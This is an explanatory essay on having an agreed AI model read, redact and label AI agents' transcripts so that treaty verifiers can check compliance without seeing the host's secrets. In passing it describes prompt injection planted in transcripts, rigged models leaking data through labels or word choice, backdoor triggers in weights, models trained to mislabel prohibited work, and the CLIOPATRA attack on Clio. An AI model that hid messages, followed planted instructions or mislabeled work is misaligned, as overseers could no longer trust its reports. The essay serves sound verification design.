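# Using an agreed AI model to redact and summarize AI agents' transcripts before verifiers see them

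## The problem and the proposed arrangement

In arms control, verification means giving one party evidence that another is keeping an agreement. Two rival states, or a regulator and a company, would also need verification if they agreed to restrict automated AI research, which is the use of AI agents to design, train and test other AI systems. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running code, opening files and calling other software. Verifiers would have to check whether the agents had done any work that the agreement prohibits.

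Under one proposal, an AI model that both sides accept beforehand does most of the checking. It reads the agents' records on the developer's premises, and the other side receives only redacted text, a summary by category or a short verdict. As far as public sources show, no state runs a treaty system of this kind. The evidence comes from published designs, a few prototypes, precedents in arms control and law, and one 2026 investigation in which outsiders read agent transcripts at OpenAI.

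The host is the developer or state whose agents produced the records. Technical papers often call it the "prover". The verifier is the party entitled to check.

### What a transcript contains

A transcript is the record of one agent run. It contains the instructions the agent received, the messages it exchanged, its reasoning text if the developer keeps it, and every tool call (such as a command to run a program) with its result. The transcript of an agent told to make training cheaper would probably contain the assignment, the code the agent changed, the test runs it launched and the size of the savings, in order and mostly in plain language.

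Little other evidence that a verifier might collect bears as directly on the question as transcripts do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, reviews more than 20 ways to check rules on large-scale AI. Baker and colleagues concluded that measurements such as power draw may show whether a data centre is developing AI or serving it to users, but are too coarse to check a rule against one particular kind of development. Interviews and whistleblower programmes reveal more, since people know what they worked on, but they depend on there being enough such people. Baker and colleagues counted 85 "core contributors" to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 712 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, and warned that automation could shrink those numbers. When agents take over the work, some of what an engineer could once have told an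 inspector may exist only in transcripts.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list stored activity logs as a verification tool because a trusted verifier could use the logs of AI systems that work on chips or algorithms to confirm that nobody is using those systems to break an agreement. They thought a minimal version could come quickly, but that making the logs robust and extending them to every run would take longer and might need new hardware.

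The detail that makes transcripts good evidence is also what a host most wants to keep secret. Baker and colleagues noted that a full declaration of how a lab used its chips contains the lab's core intellectual property, and that stored usage data can include patients' medical records or a state's classified intelligence. Harack (2026) explained in *AI Verification* that companies fear losing the insights behind their lead, and states fear that a rival will find weak points in their industrial or military systems. Transcripts can contain all of this. A tight cap on outgoing data can keep model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, from leaking because they are bulky, but it doesn't work for transcripts because a single paragraph can describe a training trick. Baker and colleagues estimated that leaking a large model's weights could require sending terabytes of data,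 while kilobytes might be enough for an algorithm.

### Two simple answers, and why they fail

Suppose a host's agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts in one quarter, and 1,000 of them come from a project the agreement prohibits. The host's managers know about the project, but the verifier does not know whether it exists.

Full disclosure would in principle settle the matter, but the verifier would receive 999,000 lawful transcripts along with the 1,000 incriminating ones, and so see a whole quarter of the host's research. Few hosts would agree to that. Letting human inspectors read the transcripts on site offers limited protection, because people remember what they read. Harack argues that programmers can write code that keeps and sends only what the job requires, and that both sides can inspect this code line by line, which is impossible with a human inspector. Having inspectors read only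 a small sample doesn't help much either. Someone who opens 100 transcripts at random has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one from the prohibited project, and will see about 100 lawful ones in the process.

The other simple answer is for the host to read its own transcripts and give verifiers a summary. The host reveals no secrets this way, but the summary proves nothing, because a host with something to hide can write the same one as a host without. Having an AI model write the summary changes little as long as the host picks the model, writes the instructions and chooses the files. Baker and colleagues split verification into two questions, adapted from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency: whether what the host declared is accurate and within the rules, and whether there is anything it did not declare. Verifiers can't answer either question from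 a summary the host controls.

The remaining methods examine the files without showing them to anyone. A fixed program could search for forbidden terms, but its writers would have to foresee every form a violation might take, and a host could evade the search by renaming things. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic procedure by which one party shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else about it. Such proofs suit claims that can be written as an exact computation, which "This transcript advances a prohibited project" hardly can. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), writing from Google, argued more generally in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that the known cryptographic methods are infeasible for open-ended questions about unstructured data, and that a capable language model might serve as the trusted third party instead.

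### The arrangement, step by step

To fix the record, the host first hands over a commitment for each transcript, which is a cryptographic hash computed from the file. The same file always gives the same hash, an altered file gives a different one, and nobody can recover the text from the hash. If the host later rewrites the 1,000 awkward transcripts, they will no longer match their hashes. A hash is commonly 32 bytes long, so a million of them take up 32 megabytes. Keeping the originals should also be cheap, since Baker and colleagues estimated that storing usage data costs on the order of 0.01% of what it costs to process the data with a large model. However, verifiers can't tell from a commitment whether the record was true and complete when the host committed to it.

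The agreed model then reads all 1,000,000 transcripts on the host's premises. The verifier needs to know that the right model ran, and the host needs to know that nothing leaked. Both might rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that runs known code, shields it from the rest of the machine and can sign a statement of what it ran, called an attestation. A risk specific to language models is prompt injection, where the model treats words in the text it reads as an instruction. The host's agents wrote much of the text, and a transcript could include a line telling any reader to class the file as routine maintenance, which a weak model might follow.

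The model's output depends on what the parties agree to. The narrowest output is a compliance label from a fixed list, such as permitted, prohibited or unsure. Giving each of a million transcripts one of three labels would produce about 200 kilobytes of information, which could be enough for a rigged model to leak an encoded algorithm. Reporting only the quarter's total for each label would convey almost no information.

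A perfect model would report 1,000 prohibited transcripts and 999,000 permitted ones. Real models make mistakes, so someone has to read a sample of the original transcripts, including some the model passed, and look for omissions, meaning relevant content that the output leaves out or labels as harmless. The host should not choose the sample. For a related purpose, Baker and colleagues suggested letting the verifier pick blindly from a list of hashes, which would work here too.

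The last part of the arrangement is a procedure for disputes. A label of "prohibited" is only an allegation, and the host may have an innocent explanation that it cannot give without revealing the secret the arrangement protects. Baker and colleagues proposed responding to ambiguous findings first with a request for clarification, then with a focused investigation, then with more intrusive methods and, in extreme cases, with a temporary shutdown of the host's computing clusters.

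### Where the parts come from

The limit on output appears in Scher and Thiergart's appendix, as part of a mechanism called an "inference classifier" (inference means running a trained model). Country X builds a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and country Y must run it on every input and output of its AI systems. Y can verify that the classifier sends back only a small amount of information, such as "permitted" or "not permitted". Flagged material is inspected further, for example by a multinational committee working on machines with no outside connection. Scher and Thiergart compared this to the content filters that chatbot companies already run, and guessed that it would take one to two years to develop and add less than 10% to the cost of inference.

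Their classifier falls short of an agreed model because they wanted to hide its workings, and even its judgements, from Y so that Y could not learn to evade it. Y would then be running a rival's unreadable program on its most secret traffic, with only the narrow output for protection. They also left open how to make sure that all traffic passes through the classifier and how to define the banned content. A rule of "nothing about cybersecurity" is far easier to enforce than "nothing for offensive cyber operations".

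Scher and Thiergart also argued that the classifier could miss most violations and still do its job, because a serious project needs many queries and one confirmed violation is enough. With the numbers above, a classifier that catches one prohibited transcript in ten would still flag about 100 of the 1,000. This holds only if the misses are roughly random. A host that finds a phrasing that the classifier misses will use it in all 1,000. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of lawful transcripts would also send the committee 9,990 false alarms, and Scher and Thiergart conceded that checking flags without leaking secrets may be hard for political as well as security reasons.

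Shumailov and colleagues, approaching the problem from computer security, asked what conditions would let parties who distrust each other trust the same model. The first is statelessness, which means the model neither learns from the data nor keeps any of it, so information from one job cannot leak into the next. The second is explicit control of information flow. The parties agree in advance what goes in and what may come out, and they can verify that the right model, prompt and limits were in force. The third is that the model is trustworthy and good enough at the task to satisfy everyone involved. They call a set-up that meets all three conditions a "trusted capable model environment". One of their examples closely resembles the treaty case on a smaller scale. A regulator wants to know whether a business stores private data as safely as it promises, and the business wants to keep its systems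 private. They agree on a model and a prompt, and the model examines the code and the database and can output only YES or NO.

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that all three conditions are only partly achievable at present. The resulting guarantees are heuristic, whereas cryptographic guarantees can be proven. Secrets may escape through side channels such as the time a computation takes. Both sides can inspect an open model, but an adversary can also work out in private which inputs fool it. It is also unsettled who should operate the system. The conditions cover the model and its surroundings but don't ensure that the input is true, which matters a good deal for treaties. For example, a business could connect the model to a cleaned-up copy of its database.

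Shumailov and colleagues ran one experiment, with discouraging though now dated results. They gave Gemini-1.5-Flash, a light Google model since superseded, a thousand random graphs and asked whether a proposed three-colouring of each was valid, meaning that no two connected points shared a colour. The model was right 35% of the time overall. When it answered yes, it was right 83% of the time, but it recognised only 14% of the valid colourings. They took this as a sign that language models suit loosely defined questions better than exact ones, so the result is weak evidence about how a current model would read transcripts.

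The AI reader also needs computers to run on. Baker and colleagues described small clusters that can receive a lot of information but send out only a little. The verifier supplies, secures and operates the chips to ensure the results are sound. The host controls the surroundings to prevent leaks. It monitors and restricts outgoing communication, supervises the operators, checks that nobody walks out with a storage device, and may need to enclose the equipment in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Fixed software, human auditors or AI agents could run the tests inside. AI agents can adapt their questions as a human would, and the operators can wipe the agents' memory afterwards.

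In mid-2025 Baker and colleagues found it unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this, and designed their protocols for fixed software instead. Models have improved a great deal since, so capability is probably a smaller worry now than reliability against a host that is trying to fool the reader. They also listed the clusters among the things that someone still has to build. Their work covered computing on the scale of thousands of chips over several months. A project that accounts for one transcript in a thousand could easily fall below that scale, so transcript reading would have to catch things that most of their other methods may miss.

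In a trial of some of the technology, the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic showed that several parties can inspect a piece of code together and then run it on one another's private data without exposing the data. Harack thinks this approach is probably good enough for commercial models and could be scaled up today. He would not assume that it protects state secrets, because current TEEs were not designed to withstand attacks by a great power. For state secrets, he proposes combining commitments made on the host's own hardware with an extremely secure neutral data centre that both sides oversee, and he expects a robust system to take a few years of research and policymaking. Agentic Witnessing and a scheme for air-gapped evaluation offer more specific designs for running the checks on private material. The OpenMined trial did not test whether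 a model can tell prohibited research from permitted research in an agent's transcript.

### Demand in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't name any particular tools. The signatories' reasons were that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone.

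Two months later the US and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, raised the question of where the governments would get information to report. No US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents to the government. In China, many of the best technical experts work in private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models, let alone its internal logs.

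Governments and companies kept making AI safety commitments without a way to check them. In November, six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security", and the companies promised to allow some independent testing. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, neither the US nor China had signed, and it was not clear how anyone would enforce the promises. On 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers from both countries, argued in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two governments can cooperate.

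## Choosing what the model may report

The agreed model reads whole transcripts, so the host's secrets are only as safe as the limits on what it may write. The parties can choose between four kinds of output: the original text with sensitive parts deleted, a summary in free text, counts of transcripts by category, and a compliance label. An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose the agreement prohibits agents from designing and testing new training methods but lets them maintain existing software, and one transcript contains this passage:

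> The agent's task was to make training Heron cheaper. It edited the data loader so that training skips any batch with loss below 0.8, and launched 12 test runs on 256 chips. Cost fell 11% with no drop in accuracy. The navy sonar team needs the new version by March.

The work breaks the agreement. The passage also gives away a trade secret (the skipping rule) and a military one (the customer).

| Output | What the verifier would receive |
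|---|---|
| Redacted text | "Task: make training of ████ cheaper. Edited the data loader so that training ████. Launched ██ test runs on ██ chips. Cost fell ██ with no drop in accuracy. ████ needs the new version by ████." |
| Free-text summary | "An agent changed a training procedure, tested the change and reported a saving." |
| Categorized counts | "Experiments on training methods: 1,000 transcripts this quarter." |
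| Compliance label | "Prohibited." |

Redacted text gives the verifier the most evidence. An inspector can follow the agent from task to edit to test and conclude that this was research, not maintenance, without relying on the model's judgement. This harms the host, because even with the blanks a rival's engineer learns that the saving came from the data loader. Excessive deletion is easy to notice, since the verifier can see the blanks and complain. A secret that the model failed to delete is also easy to notice, but only after it has been disclosed.

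With a free-text summary, the verifier learns what kind of work the agent did but has to trust the model's description. The summary might also reveal a detail the host wanted to keep private, and the host can't predict which one. Errors are hard to spot, because a summary that wrongly described the same work as "routine upkeep of data-loading code" would read just as smoothly, and only someone with the original transcript could tell.

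Counts show the verifier how much of each kind of work the host did, which can establish that a problem exists but not where it is. The risk to the host comes from the categories rather than the details. For example, a line reading "naval applications: 40,000" would reveal a military programme without quoting any transcript. The counts must add up to the number of commitments the host handed over, so the verifier can catch some errors by checking the sum, but this won't catch a transcript placed in the wrong category.

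A label on each transcript directs the verifier to particular files while revealing little of their contents. The verifier can't tell from the label alone whether it is right, but labels are the easiest output to test because an examiner can compare them with known answers and count the mistakes.

### How much each output can carry

The parties can calculate the most that a report could leak by counting the different reports the model could send. If there are N possible reports, one report carries at most log₂ N bits. A model rigged to leak data could send that much, which is far more than an honest model would reveal.

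If the model gives each transcript one of eight labels, each label carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The labels on 1,000,000 transcripts can therefore carry 3,000,000 bits, or 375 kilobytes, which could again be enough to leak an algorithm. If the verifier receives only the total for each label, the number of possible reports is the number of ways to divide 1,000,000 transcripts among eight labels, which is the binomial coefficient C(1,000,007, 7), or about 2 × 10³⁸. The whole quarter's report can then carry about 127 bits, or 16 bytes.

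No useful algorithm fits into 16 bytes, but a common type of encryption key nearly does, so a determined cheat could still send something valuable. The Agentic Witnessing design has a similar limit of 80 bits on queries. Rounding each total to the nearest thousand would cut the capacity to roughly 60 bits, but the total for a prohibited project with fewer than 500 transcripts would then round to zero. Splitting the totals by day would increase the capacity, and 90 daily tables could carry about 7,400 bits.

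The verifier can't tell from totals alone which transcripts to ask about. As a compromise, the model could report the totals first and identify individual transcripts only if the total for "prohibited" is above zero. A list of 1,000 transcripts out of 1,000,000 can carry about 11,400 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes, a small fraction of what a full set of labels could carry.

Hidden information is hardest to limit in free text. A 200-word summary has about 1,200 characters. Even if fluent English left only one bit of free choice per character, a million summaries could carry 1.2 billion bits, or 150 megabytes. A rigged model could send a bit by choosing "cut" over "reduced", so its summaries need not look odd. A short program can check a label against the agreed list and reject everything else, but no comparable program can certify that a paragraph carries nothing beyond its plain meaning. Shumailov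 and colleagues suggested defining the permitted outputs as a formal language and enforcing the definition in a separate protected environment.

Even an honest model has trouble keeping secrets out of free text, because whether a sentence reveals one depends on what the reader already knows, and a verifier advised by a rival lab knows a lot.

### Clio, a working system for categorized summaries

The closest working precedent comes from a company studying its own users. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that Anthropic built to learn what people do with its chatbot, Claude, without staff reading their conversations. It works as follows:

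1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
2. Another program converts each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a standard clustering algorithm groups answers whose numbers are close together.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
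4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private information.
5. A further model grades each description for privacy from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and the system removes those that fail. A grade of 3, which might narrow things down to a few thousand people, is a pass.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about harmful subjects. They attribute the drop partly to overlapping topics and to Claude's tendency to avoid writing convincing harmful chats for the test. The lower figure is still more relevant to a verifier, who is looking for things a host should not be doing.

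A model graded 5,000 real conversations for privacy at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the first-step answers contained private information. None of the final descriptions scored below 4. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Agent transcripts are much longer than chats, but cost is still unlikely to stop a treaty system.

In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and groups at Stanford and Oxford use the system, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). The outside groups wrote their own questions and received only categories and percentages. METR's run covered about 250,000 conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the system has handled material fairly close to agent transcripts.

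Anthropic kept more control than a verifier could accept from a host. It supplied the model, drew the sample and had staff review every category description before release. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that staff redacted or removed 1.8% of the categories in METR's run, covering about 3% of the conversations. Of the categories describing misuse, they withheld only those that showed how users got around Anthropic's safeguards, and they told the researchers why. Under a treaty, however, the 3% of conversations affected could include the prohibited project.

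Anthropic also gave a privacy team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the released data. The team identified nobody, but it linked one category to a popular open-source tool because the category's description included the tool's distinctive wording. Anthropic didn't count this as a breach of privacy, since many unrelated people used the tool, and it plans to require larger groups in future.

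That remedy suits users better than it would suit a host. Clio protects information that is rare, but a host's most valuable secrets may appear in many transcripts. A training trick that every team in a lab uses could turn up in 100,000 transcripts and pass any minimum group size. A small prohibited project could also fall below the minimum and be left out of the report. With a minimum of 50, the 1,000 prohibited transcripts in the running example would appear in the report only if the clustering put at least 50 of them in the same group.

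Readers can also identify omitted small groups by subtraction. If the report lists 70 of 100 conversations as showing low frustration and 29 as showing medium, the remaining one must have been high. Anthropic accepts this unless it leads to a real disclosure about someone. Treaty parties would have to decide whether to accept it too.

### Attacks on Clio and a stronger design

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested an attack on a local copy of Clio. The attacker knows a few facts about a target and plants specially written chats in the data. If the attack works, the planted chats land in the same group as the target's chat and make the group's description more likely to reveal the target's secret. The paper tested this on 100 artificial medical chats, each mixed with 1,000 real ones. When Claude models ran the system, an attacker who knew only the target's age, gender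 and one symptom correctly named the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from those facts alone.

The attack gets weaker as the collection grows. When the attacker knew five symptoms and answered only when confident, it extracted the disease for 26% of targets in a collection of 1,000 chats and 2% in a collection of 100,000. Every answer it gave was correct in both cases. The method also worked on software requests, where Annamalai and colleagues recovered randomly generated access keys from 56 of 100 chats.

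Clio's last safeguard, a privacy grader, flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top score. Its reasoning was that the text contained no names and that the symptoms were generic. Switching to a stronger grader didn't help.

Anthropic regards planting chats as impractical because outsiders don't know when it will draw its sample, and the planted chats would have to be picked at random from a huge volume of traffic. A treaty system would have less of this protection because it reads every transcript. The verifier's side can't write the host's transcripts directly, but a rival state could write some of the web pages that the host's agents fetch.

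*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds a simplified Clio around differential privacy, which replaces instructions to a model with a mathematical guarantee. If two collections of conversations differ by a single conversation, the probability of any given output from one is at most e^ε times its probability from the other, plus a tiny allowance δ. When ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7, and a reader of the output can't tell with any confidence whether a particular conversation was in the data.

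To achieve this, Urania adds random noise when it forms the groups and again when it measures their sizes, and it skips groups whose measured size is too small. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the description from the most frequent keywords alone, without seeing any conversation. A conversation that hijacks the keyword model can therefore corrupt only its own keywords, of which there are at most five. The ε values of the three noisy steps add up to the total ε.

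Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania with the possible diseases as its keyword list, which favoured the attacker. At ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Both settings are much looser than usual. At ε = 25 the guarantee allows a factor of about 72 billion, so it gives almost no formal protection, and the protection that remained was practical.

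Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the noise reduces the descriptions' usefulness. Annamalai and colleagues point to a substantial loss, for example in how many topics the descriptions cover. Google has since applied Urania to real conversations about making and editing images, and *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) cites tests in which evaluators preferred Urania's descriptions to ones made without privacy protection.

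The noise would do little harm to treaty counts. At ε = 1 it typically shifts a total by one or two, so a report of 1,000 prohibited transcripts would hardly change. But the noise protects only one transcript at a time, so for a fact that appears in k transcripts, the effective ε is k times as large, and a trick that appears in 100,000 of them gets no protection. A host would probably get more protection from Urania's fixed keyword list, which gives the model no words to describe the trick.

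### Redacting text with a model

A verifier who sees a suspicious label may still need to read more than the label. Shumailov and colleagues only sketched an environment in which a trusted model answers questions about private text. Duddu and He built one and measured how much it leaked in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026).

The first defence is to train the model not to repeat protected items word for word. During training, a program shifts the model's internal activations in the direction that makes it most likely to repeat an item, and the model is trained to withhold the item despite the shift. A penalty keeps its behaviour otherwise close to the original. The model could still describe the item in other words, so a separate model, the monitor, reads each answer before release. Answers without leaks go out unchanged. If the monitor finds a leak, a paraphrasing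 model rewrites the answer to remove the item and any indirect description of it while keeping the rest.

Duddu and He tested this on three small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were answering questions about a private document, finding what several private sets have in common, and answering questions from a private database. When queries were designed to extract protected items, the undefended models repeated an item in 49% to 100% of answers. The training reduced this to between 3% and 23%, and adding the monitor reduced it to 4% or less. The training occasionally increased leakage. On indirect questions about the database, one model's leakage rose from 61% to 89% after the training, then fell to 5% with the monitor.

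The models became modestly less useful. Accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge and reasoning questions fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. Scores on the tasks themselves mostly fell by three points or less, though one model's score for comparing sets fell by 14.

The figures for paraphrased leaks may be too low. Duddu and He used the same model, Qwen3-8B, as the monitor and as the judge of whether a paraphrased secret had got through, so the judge may well have missed the same leaks as the monitor. They counted word-for-word leaks by matching text, which avoids this problem. Even a system that leaks in only 1% of its answers would leak 10,000 times over a million transcripts.

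The larger difficulty is that someone has to define the protected items beforehand. Duddu and He used a standard tool that picks out things like names and places, and left detection during operation to future work. Such a tool would probably catch "navy" and "Heron" in the example above but miss "skips any batch with loss below 0.8", which consists of ordinary technical words. To protect the trick, the host would have to write it on a list of secrets and load that list into a machine the verifier helped approve.

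To measure how much a reader can infer from redacted text, Annamalai and colleagues ran the first step of Clio on their 100 medical chats with four different small models. The redacted answers still revealed the disease in 39% to 73% of cases, and the patient's gender in 53% to 63%. Tamkin and colleagues reported a much lower figure, 1.5%, but they graded ordinary chats and asked whether the text could identify someone. Clio's instructions also list names, locations and phone numbers as examples of what to remove, but not diseases. A current model with a precise list of what to remove would surely do better than these small, older ones, though nobody has shown how much better on technical secrets.

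Deleting the secret itself may not be enough to hide it. When Annamalai and colleagues gave the final descriptions to a strong language model instead of searching them for disease names, the attack's success rate rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, partly because the model could infer the disease from the remaining symptoms. Similarly, blacking out "navy sonar" achieves little if another transcript in the batch discusses underwater microphones.

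### Writing the labelling rubric

A label's meaning comes entirely from the rubric, the written instructions that define it. The rubric begins with a list of possible values. There might be eight: no AI research; maintenance of existing AI software; permitted research; prohibited work on training methods; prohibited work on model design; prohibited training of a new model; unsure; and record unreadable or incomplete. None of these values reveals who the customer was or what the research was for, because the verifier doesn't need to know.

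Each value needs a definition and worked examples of borderline cases. If the agent in the example had fixed a fault in the data loader and saved the same 11%, the right value would be maintenance. The rubric therefore has to distinguish a repair from a new method. It also has to specify whether planning an experiment counts or only running one. It should require the model to judge by the commands the agent ran and their results, and to ignore the agent's own description of its work and any claim in the transcript that someone had approved it.

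The parties have to define what gets a label. An agent can hand parts of a job to other agents, and each part may look harmless alone, so labeling whole jobs is safer than labeling each part. The parties also need a rule for transcripts that cover several activities. Clio puts each conversation in a single category, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. For a treaty, the simplest rule is to label a mixed transcript by its most serious activity.

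The list of allowed answers has to include "unsure", because otherwise the model will pick a definite answer even when the transcript doesn't support one. Anthropic warned its research partners that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one every time, however small, and the totals will overstate how often things go wrong. It recommends offering an answer such as "nothing notable" or "n/a". A treaty rubric needs both "no AI research", for when the record is clear enough to establish that there is nothing to report, and "unsure", for when it isn't clear enough to tell. "Unsure" also needs a consequence, or the host would have a reason to keep its transcripts vague. For instance, the parties could agree to a closer inspection whenever more than 2% of a quarter's transcripts get that label.

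Anthropic found that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. Its partners first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld one whole set of the Oxford results because it suspected a badly worded prompt. Treaty parties would therefore need test transcripts that closely resemble the host's real ones, and would have to repeat the tests whenever they changed the rubric.

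They should also fix the categories in advance instead of letting the model discover them, as Clio does. Two Clio runs on the same data produce different groups, and Anthropic itself recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. If the groups changed from run to run, a verifier could not tell whether a drop in prohibited work from one quarter to the next was real.

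## Choosing and certifying the model

A rubric is useful only if both sides trust the model that applies it. The host must be sure that the model reveals nothing beyond the agreed output, and the verifier must be sure that the labels are true. Each may also suspect the other of having trained the model to cheat. A host could train one to label its secret projects as maintenance, and a verifier could train one to encode the host's secrets in its answers. Measures that reassure one side tend to worry the other. For example, if the host takes the model away for a final private check for leaks, the verifier can no longer be sure that the host will return the same model.

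Arms-control engineers call the two jobs certification and authentication. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) defined certification as the procedures the owner of a secret item uses to check that the measuring equipment doesn't reveal sensitive information. Authentication covers the procedures that confirm the equipment works as specified and that nobody has modified it to give false results. Here, the host certifies the model and the verifier authenticates it.

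### Information barriers in warhead inspection

A country that has promised to dismantle nuclear warheads has to convince inspectors that a sealed container holds a warhead. A radiation detector could help, but its raw reading would also reveal how the weapon is made. Several national laboratories therefore built information barriers, which combine equipment and procedures to hide the full reading and show the inspector only a simple answer.

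Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York outlined an early information barrier in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology* (1988). According to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (1999), CIVET was later used to verify warheads and their components in US government exercises. It released only a go or no-go answer. Its designers relied on simplicity to win trust. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (2001), by Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, including Russian engineers, describes a computer with a single custom circuit board and limited functions, which left less for either side to inspect.

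*Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes a more elaborate device from Sandia National Laboratories, known as TRIS. It reduces a warhead's gamma-ray spectrum to 17 numbers, compares them with a stored template for that type of warhead, and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed". A welded steel canister holds two separate processors, a "red" one that handles the secret data and a "black" one that communicates with the operator. During a measurement, they can exchange only whole-number codes, each standing for a fixed message. No single fault can therefore release a secret, which is the main argument the host needs for certification.

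The host also supplied the equipment, because protecting warhead designs took priority. This made authentication harder than under earlier treaties, when inspectors had brought their own detectors. With TRIS, the inspector enters a number of their choice, which the device uses to compute a hash of its own programs. The inspector compares the result with one from an identical device known to be sound. A scanner then takes about ten minutes to check the canister for holes and read the random crystal pattern in its welds, which identifies that canister.

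The UK and Norway began designing a third device together in 2007. The two governments reported in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) that it gives a pass or fail depending on whether the ratio between two plutonium isotopes exceeds an agreed threshold. The partners wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in assembly code, to learn which was easier to authenticate. They tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved it, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. They still described it as a research tool and expected several obstacles to using it in a real inspection.

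### What the engineers never solved

Both sides want to be the last to examine the equipment in private. To resolve this, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed that the two sides design the device together and the host certify several copies. The verifier would then pick one copy at random for the inspection and take at least one other back to its laboratory to disassemble. If the host had rigged every copy, the verifier would have the evidence in its laboratory, and if the host had rigged only one, the verifier would probably pick a different copy for the inspection.

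Random selection doesn't remove the problem of the hidden switch, a feature that makes a device behave correctly in tests and give false results in use. Tolk warned that performance testing will not detect one. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007), a paper by a Russian weapons laboratory and Sandia, describes two things a switch needs, a mechanism in the device that can alter the result and a hidden channel that can turn it on. Kryukov and colleagues thought that engineers with full documentation would find any switch in the software by reading it one processor command at a time. They saw no way to rule out a switch in the chips' silicon, so they proposed shielding the device from any signal that could activate one.

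Testing the device on site was also difficult. MacArthur and colleagues could hardly imagine how a verifier would place a test sample in it without the host knowing which sample it was. A working barrier also doesn't establish what the host has put in front of it. *The UK - Norway Initiative* (2012), a workshop report, called this the initialisation problem, the problem of making sure that "a warhead in a box" is really a warhead. The workshop's participants agreed that equipment both sides could trust still needed major development, and they didn't settle how much confidence would be enough.

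In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2010), a group of professional vulnerability assessors named information barriers among the measures most likely to become "security theater", which makes people feel safer without protecting them.

### What changes when the device is a language model

A model is easier to copy than a radiation detector. Every copy of the weights is identical, which a hash can confirm in minutes, so the verifier and the host can each test their own copy at home for months. This largely resolves the dispute over who gets to inspect the model last in private, but the same dispute remains for the computers that run it.

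Reading the model is much harder. TRIS compares 17 numbers by a published formula, whereas a language model contains billions of numbers, and nobody can yet work out from them everything the model will do. In Kryukov and colleagues' terms, the weights are software but must be treated like silicon, because both sides can have the complete file and still not know whether it contains a switch.

Shielding the model from outside signals doesn't help either. A hidden trigger in a language model can be a phrase or a pattern of characters, and the host's agents could include it in the transcripts the model has to read.

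Complexity was already a problem for warhead equipment. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control*, a later Sandia paper, notes that all but the simplest measurements need a complex processor, which makes certification and authentication slow. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on checking how rival states use AI chips, claims that three decades of work failed to produce mutually trusted electronics beyond very minimal chips. It recommends giving each party its own computer instead.

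### Candidate models

The simplest choice is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Neither side needs the other's permission to test it, and outside researchers may already have found many of its faults. The parties could also pick a model released before anyone proposed the agreement, because it is unlikely to contain a backdoor meant for this use. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) describes a warhead detector built around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. Nobody designing that chip expected it to measure warheads, so a backdoor for that purpose is similarly unlikely.

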